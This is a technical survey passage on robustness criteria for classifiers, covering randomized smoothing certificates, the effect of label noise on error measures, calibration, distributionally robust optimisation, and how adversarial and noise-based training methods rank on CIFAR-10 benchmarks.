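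For any $h$, $\Phi^{-1}$ of the vote share changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance as $x$ moves. The method therefore provides a Lipschitz constant, which other all-points guarantees require as an assumption.

The true vote share is unknown, so the certificate uses a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on it. The method picks the leading class from a small first sample, then estimates that class's share from fresh votes, because using the same votes for both would bias the estimate. If 990 of 1,000 fresh votes go to the leading class, its true share is at least 98.3% with 95% confidence, and the radius falls from 0.58 to 0.53. If the vote is too close, the method gives no answer.

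Certifying a large radius again requires showing that failures are very rare, which takes many samples. With 100,000 unanimous votes and 99.9% confidence, the radius is 0.95 at $\sigma=0.25$. Doubling the radius at the same noise level would take about 500 trillion unanimous votes. More noise increases the radius for a given vote share but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images.

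The certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. It also doesn't cover $h$, which can still have errors close to $x$. When $h$ has fitted mislabeled examples, the smoothed classifier's majority vote overrides the errors in the tiny regions around them, as long as few of the noisy copies fall there. For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.58 covers a change of about 2.7 brightness levels in all 3,072 values at once, which is less than the 8 levels that attacks in robustness tests often use.

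## What do criteria on the whole distribution measure, and what do they hide?

Counting a model's failures on a test set gives its true failure rate only if the test labels are right, because wrong labels cause some correct predictions to be counted as failures. If the wrong labels are random, the average error still ranks models correctly, whereas a single wrong label can change the result of a criterion that covers every point. But the average does not depend on which cases a model gets wrong, so two models with the same average error can be wrong about entirely different people.

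### Average error under random flips

Suppose a two-class model has a true error rate $R$, and each test label flips with probability $\eta$, whatever the input and class. The model disagrees with a recorded label if it is right and the label flipped, or if it is wrong and the label did not flip. Its measured error is therefore

$$(1-R)\,\eta+R\,(1-\eta)=\eta+(1-2\eta)R .$$

When a fraction $\eta=0.2$ of the labels flip, models with true errors of 5% and 10% have measured errors of 23% and 26%. As long as fewer than half of the labels flip, the better model has the lower measured error. Anyone who knows $\eta$ can also recover the true error, since $(0.23-0.2)/0.6$ is 5%. The noise increases the amount of test data needed to tell the models apart, because the gap between their error rates shrinks from five percentage points to three and both measured rates vary more from sample to sample.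 If each model has its own test set, reaching the same confidence takes about 7.5 times as many examples.

With $K$ classes and flips equally likely to produce any other class, the factor $1-2\eta$ becomes $1-\eta K/(K-1)$. For ten classes, it stays positive until 90% of the labels are wrong. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) illustrates this with a network trained on MNIST digits, 36% of which had wrong labels. The network's accuracy on noisy labels was linearly related to its accuracy on clean labels, so a noisy validation set should be enough to decide when to stop training.

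The ranking can change when the flip rate $\eta(x)$ depends on the input. An error at $x$ adds $1-2\eta(x)$ to the measured error, so errors on noisy inputs count for less. Suppose half of all photographs are blurred and 40% of the blurred ones have flipped labels, while the sharp ones all have correct labels. Even a model that makes no mistakes then has a measured error of 20%. A model that is wrong on 6% of the photographs, all of them sharp, has a measured error of 20% + 6% = 26%. Another that is wrong on 10%, all of them blurred, has a lower measured error of 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 22%, even though it makes more mistakes.

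A model with no true errors would still rank first in this example, with a measured error of 20%. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proves that minimising error on labels with input-dependent noise finds the best model if every flip rate is below one half and that model makes no mistakes on clean labels. Real problems seldom have such a model.

### Losses that preserve the ranking

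Training usually minimises a smoother loss than the number of errors, and random flips can change how such a loss ranks models. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) explains why. Suppose that, with probability $p$, a random draw from all $C$ classes replaces the true label. The mean loss on the noisy labels is then

$$(1-p)\,E\big[L(h(x),y)\big]+\frac pC\,E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{C}L(h(x),k)\Big].$$

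The first term is proportional to the mean loss on clean labels. The second sums the prediction's losses over all possible labels. If this sum is the same for every prediction, the loss is called symmetric, and the noise leaves the ranking unchanged. The error count is symmetric because a predicted class is wrong for $C-1$ of the $C$ labels. With two classes, the absolute error is also symmetric, because a model that gives class 1 probability $q$ has losses of $1-q$ and $q$ under the two labels, which sum to 1.

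Log loss, the usual choice for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the label. It is not symmetric, because a confident prediction has a very large loss under the other label. Suppose one model always gives the right class 99% probability and another always gives it 80%. On clean labels their log losses are 0.01 and 0.22. With 20% of labels flipped, they are 0.93 and 0.50, so the less confident model now looks better.

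If the flip rate is known, there is another remedy, which Natarajan and colleagues proposed in 2013. It replaces the loss with

$$\frac{(1-\eta)\,L(h(x),\tilde y)-\eta\,L(h(x),\text{other label})}{1-2\eta},$$

where $\tilde y$ is the recorded label. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the true label. For the error count at $\eta=0.2$, a disagreement with the recorded label scores $4/3$ and an agreement scores $-1/3$. A measured error of 23% then gives an average score of 0.05, which is the true error rate.

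### When ignoring label noise is nearly optimal

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, examine how much accuracy a learner loses by treating noisy labels as if they were clean. Their analysis allows the noise to depend on the input. For two classes, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the true label at $x$ is 1 and $\tilde p(x)$ the probability that the recorded label is 1. The relative signal strength at $x$ is

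$$\max\Big\{\frac{\tilde p(x)-\tfrac12}{p(x)-\tfrac12},\,0\Big\}.$$

If 20% of labels flip at random, it is 0.6 everywhere. It is zero wherever the more common recorded label is the wrong one.

Suppose the signal strength exceeds $\kappa$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A learner picks the model with the fewest disagreements from a class of VC dimension $V$ that contains the best classifier for the noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithms, its expected error exceeds the smallest possible error by at most

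$$\varepsilon+\text{order}\Big(\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac Vn}\Big).$$

They also prove that no method using only noisy labels can guarantee an excess below $\varepsilon/2$ plus a term of order $1/(\kappa\sqrt n)$. A learner with no other knowledge of the problem can therefore gain little from a more elaborate method. The $\varepsilon$ does not shrink as $n$ grows, because more data with the same systematic mistakes does not correct them. Noise leaves the best classifier unchanged for every possible distribution of true labels only if the noise is symmetric.

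The theorem does not justify training a large network directly on noisy labels, which it can memorise. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabelled 40% of the images, the classifier reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for the best specialised method. On CIFAR-100 with human errors, it reached 83.2%, compared with 73.8%. Part of the advantage on CIFAR-100 probably comes from DINOv2, which learned from far more images than either dataset contains.

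### Matching frequencies instead of labels

A model can also output a probability for each class, and we can compare these probabilities with how often the labels occur. The model does not have to reproduce individual labels. If 19 of 20 nearly identical inputs have label 1, a good model gives label 1 a probability of about 0.95 for all 20, including the one with label 0.

A proper scoring rule is a loss whose average is smallest when the reported probability equals the true one. Squared error is an example. If the label is 1 with probability $p$ and the model reports $q$, then

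$$E\big[(y-q)^2\big]=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2 .$$

The first term comes from the randomness of the label, and no model can reduce it. The second term is zero only when $q=p$. Log loss is also proper, but absolute error is not. The mean absolute error is $p+(1-2p)q$, which is linear in $q$, so a report of 0 or 1 always minimizes it.

No symmetric two-class loss can identify the true probability $p$. If $L(q,0)=c-L(q,1)$, the mean loss is $(2p-1)L(q,1)+(1-p)c$, so the best $q$ depends only on whether $p$ is above or below one half. We therefore have to choose between a loss that random label flips cannot affect and one that recovers probabilities. A proper score on noisy labels recovers the frequency of the recorded labels. With 20% flips, a true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.77, and converting it back requires knowing the flip rate.

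### Calibration, overall and within groups

A model is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives a probability $q$, a share $q$ have label 1. This is weaker than reporting the true probability at each input. If 5% of mail is spam, a filter that gives every message a 5% chance of being spam is perfectly calibrated and useless. A proper score does penalise this filter. Let $c(q)$ be the actual share of 1s among the inputs that get the score $q$. The mean squared error then splits into two parts:

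$$E\big[(q-c(q))^2\big]+E\big[c(q)(1-c(q))\big].$$

The first part measures miscalibration and is zero for this filter. The second part is 0.0475. Both would be zero for a filter that separated spam perfectly.

Calibration can also hide opposite errors in different groups. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% risk of relapse. If 10% of the 500 younger patients and 50% of the 500 older patients relapse, the prediction matches the overall relapse rate but is off by 20 percentage points in each group. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring approximate calibration within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so the same patient can belong to the groups of older patients, diabetic patients and older diabetic patients.

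One way to meet this criterion is to correct a model repeatedly. The analyst looks for a combination of group and score where the average label differs from the score by more than the tolerance, then shifts those scores by the difference. If the combination covers a share $w$ of inputs and the difference is $g$, the shift lowers the mean squared error by $wg^2$. The error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must end.

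The number of examples needed from each group grows slowly with the number of groups checked. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the share of 1s in one combination to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 740 fresh examples from that combination. Doing so for 1,000 combinations at once takes about 2,100 from each. Rare combinations are harder to check, because collecting 2,100 examples of one that covers 0.1% of inputs takes a total sample of about two million. Since groups must be large enough to check, multicalibration, like group-wise coverage, does not give a guarantee for each individual input.

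Wrong labels can make a calibrated model unfair. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) studies data sets in which the rate of wrong labels differs between demographic groups, and looks for models with equal calibration across groups on the true labels. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors miss a quarter of the cases in one group. A model calibrated on the records gives that group an average risk of 15%, and an audit that uses the same records would not detect the underestimate.

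### Stopping when the residuals match the noise

For numerical labels, the discrepancy principle compares the size of the residuals with the size of the noise. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, even the true function has a mean squared residual of about $\sigma^2$. The analyst therefore makes the fit closer, for example by training for longer, and stops as soon as

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(h(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\tau\sigma^2,$$

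where $\tau$ is 1 or slightly more. This keeps the fit from going clearly below the noise level, where the law of robustness applies.

The principle needs an accurate value for $\sigma$. If the analyst's value is too low, the model fits some of the noise, and if it is too high, training stops before the model has captured the target. Chance also matters in small samples. The mean of 50 squared Gaussian errors typically differs from $\sigma^2$ by about 20%, compared with 1.4% for the mean of 10,000.

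A single outlier can make the principle fail. If the chemist's timing errors have a standard deviation of 1 second, she should stop when the mean squared residual reaches about 1. But on any sensible curve, the flask that took an hour adds about 260,000 to the mean squared residual over 50 runs. She could reach 1 only by bending the curve to fit the outlier.

Even without outliers, an uneven fit can still have the right average. A curve that passes exactly through 45 of the runs and misses the other five by 3.2 seconds each also has a mean squared residual of about 1. Residuals exist only where there are data, so the principle cannot detect errors in her gap between 60 and 80 °C.

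### The worst average over nearby distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) addresses some of what an average hides. It minimises the largest mean loss over all distributions $Q$ within a distance $r$ of the data distribution $P$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le r}\ E_Q[\text{loss}_\theta].$$

The outcome depends on which distance $D$ we use. Some distances compare only the weights that $Q$ and $P$ give to each example. If no example may get more than $1/\tau$ times its original weight, the largest mean loss is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau$, by the reweighting description given earlier.

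*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses CVaR to protect groups that nobody has identified. The permitted reweightings include putting all the weight on any group that makes up at least a share $\tau$ of the data, so that group's mean loss cannot exceed $\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau$. If $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is 0.5, every group of 10% or more has a mean loss of at most 0.5.

Other limits on the weights emphasise different parts of the loss distribution. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) compares how fast the worst-case mean rises as the set of distributions starts to grow. If each example can get up to $1+s$ times its weight, for a small $s$, the worst case shifts weight from the examples with the smallest loss to the rest, which raises the mean by $s$ times the difference between the mean and the smallest loss. Another set allows a share $s$ of the total weight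 to move to the worst fifth of the examples, which raises the mean by $s$ times the difference between $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2}$ and the mean. For the ten losses used earlier (seven zeros, 1, 2 and 7) and $s=0.1$, the mean rises from 1 to 1.1 with the first set and to 1.35 with the second.

Wasserstein distances instead measure how far the data points have to move to turn one distribution into another. The infinity-Wasserstein distance is the largest distance that any point has to move. A radius of $r$ therefore allows every point to move by up to $r$, and the worst distribution moves each one to the place nearby where its loss is highest. This gives

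$$\max_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P)\le r}E_Q[\text{loss}]=E_P\Big[\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le r}\text{loss}(x+v)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the mean loss under attack, which adversarial training minimises. This mean is the adversarial risk when the loss is the error count. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) and *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) both prove the identity under mild conditions. A requirement on every point of each neighbourhood is therefore equivalent to a requirement on the mean over a family of distributions.

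The Wasserstein-1 distance limits only the average movement, which gives an attacker more freedom. With 100 points and a radius of 0.1, the attacker can move every point by 0.1 or a single point by 10. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) restates an exact result for a linear model with weights $w$ and absolute error as the loss. If only the inputs can move and distance is Euclidean, the worst-case mean loss within radius $r$ is the ordinary mean loss plus $r\lVert w\rVert$. Since $\lVert w\rVert$ is the model's Lipschitz constant, this form of DRO is ordinary fitting with a penalty on steep models.

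### Why outliers attract the weight

Reweighting towards high losses helps neglected groups, but outliers also have high losses. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the data are outliers with the highest losses, they get a share $\varepsilon/\tau$ of the weight in $\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau$. With 5% outliers and $\tau=0.1$, they get half of the weight in training.

Zhai and colleagues observed the effect in a small network trained to predict reoffending from 5,049 criminal records. Two forms of DRO gave lower and much less stable accuracy than ordinary training. They then removed 1,000 records with high losses, 200 at a time, and both methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, the problems returned, while ordinary training got only slightly worse.

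Their own method, DORO, first discards the share $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest losses and then calculates CVaR on the rest. For the ten losses, discarding the 7 as a suspected outlier lowers $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2}$ from 4.5 to about 1.6. The table gives test accuracy on two larger tasks, detecting toxic online comments (CivilComments) and recognising blond hair in photographs (CelebA), each with 16 overlapping groups.

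| Training method | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0% | 64.6% | 53.9% |
| CVaR | 89.1% | 63.9% | 66.4% |
| CVaR with DORO | 90.5% | 68.0% | 72.2% |

On CivilComments, plain CVaR lowered average accuracy without improving worst-group accuracy, and DORO raised both relative to CVaR. The evidence for the worst-group gain is weak because the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap. Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the final models and found no satisfactory way to choose without them, which undermines the claim that the method works when the groups are unknown.

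Like trimmed fitting, DORO can discard a genuine minority group. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the images, so discarding 1% could remove all of it. In one series of CelebA tests, worst-group accuracy peaked when DORO discarded 0.5% and fell when it discarded much more.

### Outliers and shifts at the same time

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, deal with data in which every point may have moved slightly and a share $\varepsilon$ may be arbitrary. They use a Wasserstein distance that ignores the share $\varepsilon$ of the data that would be most costly to move, and consider only distributions with limited variance. If the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the resulting model's mean loss on clean data exceeds the best possible by at most order

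$$K\big(r+\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}\big),$$

where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the best model's loss and $d$ is the dimension of the data. They prove that no method can improve on this in general, although $d$ can be replaced by a smaller number if the loss depends on only a few combinations of the inputs. In a regression test, they multiplied the inputs of 10% of the examples by 8 and the labels by about $-64$. Their method stayed close to the best model as long as it allowed for at least 10% outliers.

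Li and colleagues object that this approach still gives outliers extra weight. As $r$ goes to zero, the version that Nietert and colleagues solve in practice tends to $\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}$, the mean loss after dropping the lowest fraction $\varepsilon$. For the ten losses and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it drops one of the zeros and keeps the 7. The bound still holds because the set of distributions contains the clean one, but the method protects against outliers in future data and does not remove them from the training data.

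Li and colleagues therefore treat the shift and the outliers separately. They write the shift as a penalty on $\lVert w\rVert$, and at each training step they replace an average over the data with an estimate that outliers cannot move far. For linear predictors and convex losses with a bounded slope, they prove that the error is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and does not grow with the dimension. The number of examples needed grows roughly as $d/\varepsilon$. They also point out that no one has proved that the DORO algorithm finds a good solution.

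### Mistakes that an accurate average does not locate

None of these criteria identifies the people for whom a model is wrong. For the model with a true error of 5% and a measured error of 23%, an average of 23 in every 100 predictions disagree with the recorded label. Of those, 19 are correct predictions with a wrong label, and four are real mistakes. The fifth mistake is among the 77 predictions that agree with the label. An analyst who knows the flip rate can work out these totals but can't tell which predictions are the mistakes.

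*Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "lottery of mistakes". It counts a prediction as regretful if it looks right but is wrong, or looks wrong but is right. In the example, the 19 correct predictions that look wrong and the one mistake that looks right make up 20% of predictions, the same as the flip rate. With two classes, the share of regretful predictions equals the flip rate for any model, because checking a prediction against its recorded label gives the wrong result exactly when the label is wrong.

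They tested the effect on five sets of medical records. In the mortality dataset, they relabelled 40% of the positive cases as negative. A logistic regression that ignored the noise had an error of 33.2% on the true labels, and training with Natarajan's corrected loss reduced this to 19.4%. The share of regretful predictions stayed at 19.5%, which shows that a large gain in average accuracy leaves just as many predictions misjudged from the records. This does not show that the correction failed to help patients, because the share could hardly have changed given how it is defined.

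The number of people whose labels might be wrong can be far larger than the number whose labels are wrong. Nagaraj and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 10% of patients and a test that misses 10% of the cases. Only 1% of all patients have a wrong result, but any of the 91% with a negative result could be one of them.

To find the likely mistakes, the method generates many plausible versions of the clean labels, trains a model on each, and records how often the model disagrees with the labels for each patient. If the disagreement rate is high, the example can be removed or the prediction withheld. On records of patients with shock, with 20% of the positive labels flipped, withholding the 40% of predictions that this method rated most doubtful gave a lower error on the rest than withholding the 40% with the least confident scores. The method needs a correct model of the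 noise, including how often each kind of label flips.

Any method that uses only the data needs some such assumption. Suppose 30% of a certain kind of patient have a positive record. Every record may be right, or 40% of these patients may be ill and the test may miss a quarter of them, in which case 14% of those with a negative record are ill. Both possibilities produce the same distribution of records, so no algorithm can distinguish them from the records alone, however many it has.

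A second test can help. If it also misses a quarter of the cases, independently of the first, only 4% of patients with two negative results are ill. But if both tests miss the same patients, for instance because their disease is at an early stage, the figure stays at 14%.

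## How do the criteria rank the same models?

Different criteria can rank different models first. The ranking can also depend on a single wrong test label, the size of the perturbations, and which test inputs count.

### One wrong test label

Suppose we test two models on separate sets of 100 inputs. Model A has ninety errors of 0.1, nine of 0.5 and one of 5. Model B has an error of 0.6 on every input. We then find that the test label behind A's largest error was wrong, and that A's real error on that input is 0.1.

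| Criterion | A, as recorded | A, label corrected | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.185 | 0.136 | 0.6 |
| 95% quantile, $q_{0.05}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Maximum | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With the wrong label, the mean and the quantile rank A above B, while CVaR and the maximum rank B above A. With the corrected label, all four rank A above B. A single false error must exceed 0.6 under the maximum, 1 under CVaR and 46.5 under the mean to put A behind B. Under the quantile, no single error can do so, and it would take six errors above 0.6.

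If both models had been tested on the same inputs, B's prediction would have been within 0.6 of the wrong label, and so at least 4.3 from the right one. Correcting the label would then make A look better and B look much worse.

A small test set can also make the ranking unreliable. Suppose the error of 5 is real and we sample only ten of A's 100 points. We miss that error nine times in ten, and A then looks better by every criterion. When we find it, B looks better by the maximum, and in 59% of those cases by the mean too, because one error of 5 adds 0.5 to a mean over ten points. The worst 5% of ten points is half a point, so CVaR and the quantile both equal the largest error and rank the models as the maximum does.

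### Three winners in one experiment

In 2022, Robey and colleagues compared ten training methods on CIFAR-10. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 brightness levels and drew 100 random perturbations of every test image. The last two columns of the table give the shares of all test images for which the network correctly classified at least 90 and at least 99 of the 100 perturbed versions. DALE is another form of adversarial training.

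| Training method | No perturbation | PGD attack | 90% of perturbations | 99% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 1.3% | 86.4% | 79.2% |
| Random noise added | 94.2% | 1.1% | 86.4% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 47.1% | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.8% | 50.0% | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| CVaR | 93.8% | 0.7% | 91.5% | 88.6% |

Standard training was best without perturbation, DALE was best under attack, and CVaR training was best when the network had to be right on 99% of perturbations. Standard training beat PGD training when 10% of perturbations could fail, but did worse than PGD training when only 1% could.

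At the 1% tolerance, Robey and colleagues' method led PGD training by more than six percentage points and DALE by 5.7, although they report a lead of more than six points over every other method. The lead was much smaller on two other data sets, at 1.8 points for photographs of house numbers and 0.2 points for MNIST. On MNIST, PGD training kept 94% accuracy under attack, compared with 26% for CVaR training, so there was little reason to prefer CVaR.

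A hundred perturbations are also a weak test of any one image. An image with a single failure passes, but by the Clopper–Pearson bound its true failure rate could be as high as 4.7%.

### Which images count?

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison of 229 models trained on seven data sets, found instead that adversarial training usually gave better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it.

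Much of the disagreement arises because Robey and colleagues divide by the number of test images, while PRBench divides by the number that the model classifies correctly without perturbation. Multiplying a PRBench share by the model's clean accuracy (its accuracy without perturbation) gives the share of all images. The table makes this conversion for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. An image passes if the network classifies at least 99% of its perturbed versions correctly. KL-PGD is a variant of PGD training whose attack searches for the largest change in the predicted probabilities.

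| Training method | Clean accuracy | Passing, of images first classified correctly | Passing, of all images | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 3 |
| Random noise added | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 98.1% | 85.9% | 27 |

Among the first four methods, PGD training goes from first place to last. The conversion works in the other direction too. If we divide the 2022 figures by clean accuracy, PGD training scores 97.6%, CVaR training 94.4% and standard training 83.9%, which is the order that PRBench reports. (The division is approximate, because a few images may be misclassified without perturbation but pass with it.)

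Zhang and colleagues treat the wider denominator as a possible mistake in the 2022 code. They rightly argue that a model which keeps giving the same wrong answer under perturbation is not robust in any useful sense. But the formula that Robey and colleagues published already counts a stable wrong answer as a failure, because it compares each prediction with the true label. Their results fit the formula. The PGD-trained network scored 82.3%, but it would have scored well above its clean accuracy of 84.4% if stable wrong answers had counted as successes.

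The narrower denominator is still useful because it separates a model's stability from its accuracy. An engineer who has already chosen a model can use it to see how many new errors the noise will cause. Noise causes new errors on 9.7% of all images for the standard network and only 1.7% for the PGD-trained one, a difference that is easy to miss in the totals of 85.2% and 82.2%.

The pass rate on correctly classified images is a poor basis for choosing between models, because each model is scored on a different set of images. A model can improve its score by misclassifying the difficult ones. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" would pass on 100% of the images it first classifies correctly, and on 10% of all images. The standard network passes on 85.2% of all images, which is more than the PGD-trained network classifies correctly even without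 noise. Pass rates on correctly classified images therefore cannot show that the PGD-trained network is more stable on the same images. The pass rate on all images is better for ranking models, with clean accuracy reported next to it.

One advantage of the narrower denominator, which counts only images first classified correctly, is that wrong test labels affect it less. If a model is right about an image whose recorded label is wrong, the image counts as misclassified and is excluded. Suppose 5% of test labels are wrong at random and a model passes on 90% of images. Its measured share of all images falls to about 85.5%, while its share of the images first classified correctly hardly changes. But random errors lower every model's share of all images in roughly the same proportion, so they should not change the ranking.

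### Differences that remain

The choice of denominator does not fully explain why the rankings differ. With all images counted, CVaR training beat added noise by 9.4 points in the 2022 experiment but lost to it by 6.2 points in PRBench.

The CVaR-trained network from 2022 had 93.8% clean accuracy and almost none under attack, while the one in PRBench had 89.9% clean accuracy and 33% under a 20-step PGD attack. AutoAttack reduced that 33% to zero, so it mostly reflects a PGD attack that was too weak. Robey and colleagues found that a smaller $\rho$ lowers clean accuracy and raises accuracy under PGD attack, so a smaller $\rho$ in PRBench could explain the weaker CVaR result. It would not explain why added noise barely helped in 2022 but raised the share of all images by 4 points in PRBench.

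Adversarial training has the advantage when perturbations are larger. PRBench also reports the average share of perturbations classified correctly at radii well beyond the training radius of 8/255 (about 0.03). The next table shows these shares, again multiplied by clean accuracy so that they cover every image.

| Training method | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.10 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
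| Uniform noise added | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise added | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

Under uniform perturbations with a radius of 0.12, KL-PGD scores highest when all images count. By the same measure, PGD training overtakes training with added uniform noise between 0.08 and 0.10, but doesn't match training with added Gaussian noise until 0.12. When only the images that each model initially classified correctly count, PGD training scores slightly higher than KL-PGD at 0.12 (94.9% to 94.7%), and both score well above training with added noise. Under Gaussian perturbations at 0.12, PGD training scores clearly higher than training with Gaussian noise (76.7% to 65.8%).

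The ranking also depends on the network. With ViT-Large, a large image network pretrained on other images, the model given standard training passes on 94.9% of all CIFAR-10 images at the 1% tolerance, compared with 86.5% for the model given PGD training. At a radius of 0.12, the standard model is still slightly ahead, with 86.7% to 85.6%. Standard training takes 82 seconds per epoch, and PGD training takes 950.

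Zhang and colleagues conclude that probabilistic robustness comes "for free" with adversarial training. This is true for someone who already needs protection against attacks and has accepted the loss of clean accuracy, which is about 11 points for both PGD-trained networks. For someone who expects only small random disturbances, adding noise to the training images works better and loses less clean accuracy.

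### Training on the widest region of errors

Ordinary adversarial training looks for the perturbation with the highest loss, which may lie in a tiny region that random noise almost never reaches. Suppose a network is badly wrong on 0.1% of an image's neighbourhood and slightly wrong on another 5%. Correcting the 5% region would make the network probabilistically robust at a 1% tolerance, but correcting only the 0.1% region would not.

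AT-PR, a method from Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (2025), targets the second kind of region. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the method tries to find the misclassified point surrounded by the largest ball of other misclassified points. An exact search is infeasible, so the method starts several PGD attacks from random points, estimates how far each result is from the decision boundary, and trains on the one furthest inside an error region.

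Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested 38 models and report larger gains in probabilistic robustness than worst-case training gives. In PRBench, the gain on CIFAR-10 is small. AT-PR passes on 98.2% of the images it first classifies correctly, and PGD training on 98.0%. With about 8,500 such images per model, this gap is about one standard error. Over all images, AT-PR scores 84.8% and PGD training 82.2%, because AT-PR has higher clean accuracy (86.4%). But KL-PGD reaches 85.9%, and AT-PR takes 160 seconds per epoch, about six times as long.

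### Probabilistic adversarial training

Another method, from *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), starts from random noise and takes 100 small steps towards an image that is close to the original but has a high loss. It then gives the images with the highest losses slightly less weight in training. The table shows the paper's results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The shares at a radius of 0.1 exceed clean accuracy for the three adversarial methods, so they must exclude images that the network misclassified before any perturbation. The last column restates the shares at 0.2 as shares of all images.

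| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD attack | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 | Noise of 0.2, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 0% | 49.8% | 16.4% | 15.3% |
| PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% | 63.2% |
| AT-PR | 80.3% | 40.6% | 95.3% | 78.2% | 62.8% |
| Probabilistic adversarial | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% | 66.5% |

The new method performs best under heavy noise but is the weakest of the three adversarial methods under attack. At a radius of 0.1, it leads PGD training by only 0.3 points. AT-PR has lower clean accuracy than PGD training here but higher in PRBench, so their order depends on training details. Khastgir and Zhao worked on both new methods and on PRBench, so a comparison by an independent group would be useful.

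The theory behind the method is simpler than it looks. A misclassified image gives its true class a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss is at least $\log 2$, or 0.69. By Markov's inequality,

$$\text{share of perturbations misclassified}\ \le\ \frac{\text{mean log loss under noise}}{\log 2}.$$

For example, if the mean log loss around an image is 0.007, at most about 1% of perturbations can be misclassified. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir derive a lower bound that is a version of this inequality. Improving the bound means reducing the mean loss under random noise, which training with added noise already does.

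The implemented algorithm is closer to adversarial training. Its weights are proportional to $e^{-0.001\times\text{loss}}$, so an image with a loss of 10 gets only 1% less weight than one with a loss of zero. The paper attributes a gain of up to 3 points to these weights, from 64.0% to 67.1% in a test on CIFAR-100. Such small differences in weight seem unlikely to produce that gain, and random variation between training runs may explain part of it. The method may instead do well under heavy noise because it penalises distance from the original image without setting a fixed limit, so the training examples can lie further away.

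The 100 steps make training slow compared with PGD training, which uses ten. One epoch takes about seven minutes on a single graphics card, so a full run of 100 epochs takes nearly 12 hours.

### Wrong labels and small training sets

Robey and colleagues, PRBench and the 2026 experiments all use standard data sets with unaltered labels and full training sets, so their rankings may not hold for noisy or sparse data.

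CIFAR-10 itself contains some wrong labels. *Soften to Defend* (2024) shows examples, such as a dog labelled as a cat, and argues that they worsen robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines as adversarial training continues. It also shows that the assessment of a network's calibration can depend on whether the images are attacked. On unperturbed images, adversarial training produced better-calibrated probabilities than standard training, but its calibration error on attacked images rose sharply as training went on.

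*Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (2023) tests training methods on CIFAR-10 with 20% and 40% of the labels changed. Its method alters some training images to raise the loss and others to lower it. Most of the wrongly labelled images were altered to lower the loss, and by the largest amounts, which reduced their influence on the network. The comparison under label noise uses average error, so we cannot tell whether maximum error or CVaR would rank the methods the same way.

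Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir suggest that their weights also reduce the influence of mislabelled images. They do not test this, and a 1% reduction in weight would make very little difference.

The experiments described earlier, by Zhai and colleagues on criminal records and by Peng and Yang on regression, suggest that label noise hurts most when the criterion depends on a few extreme points.

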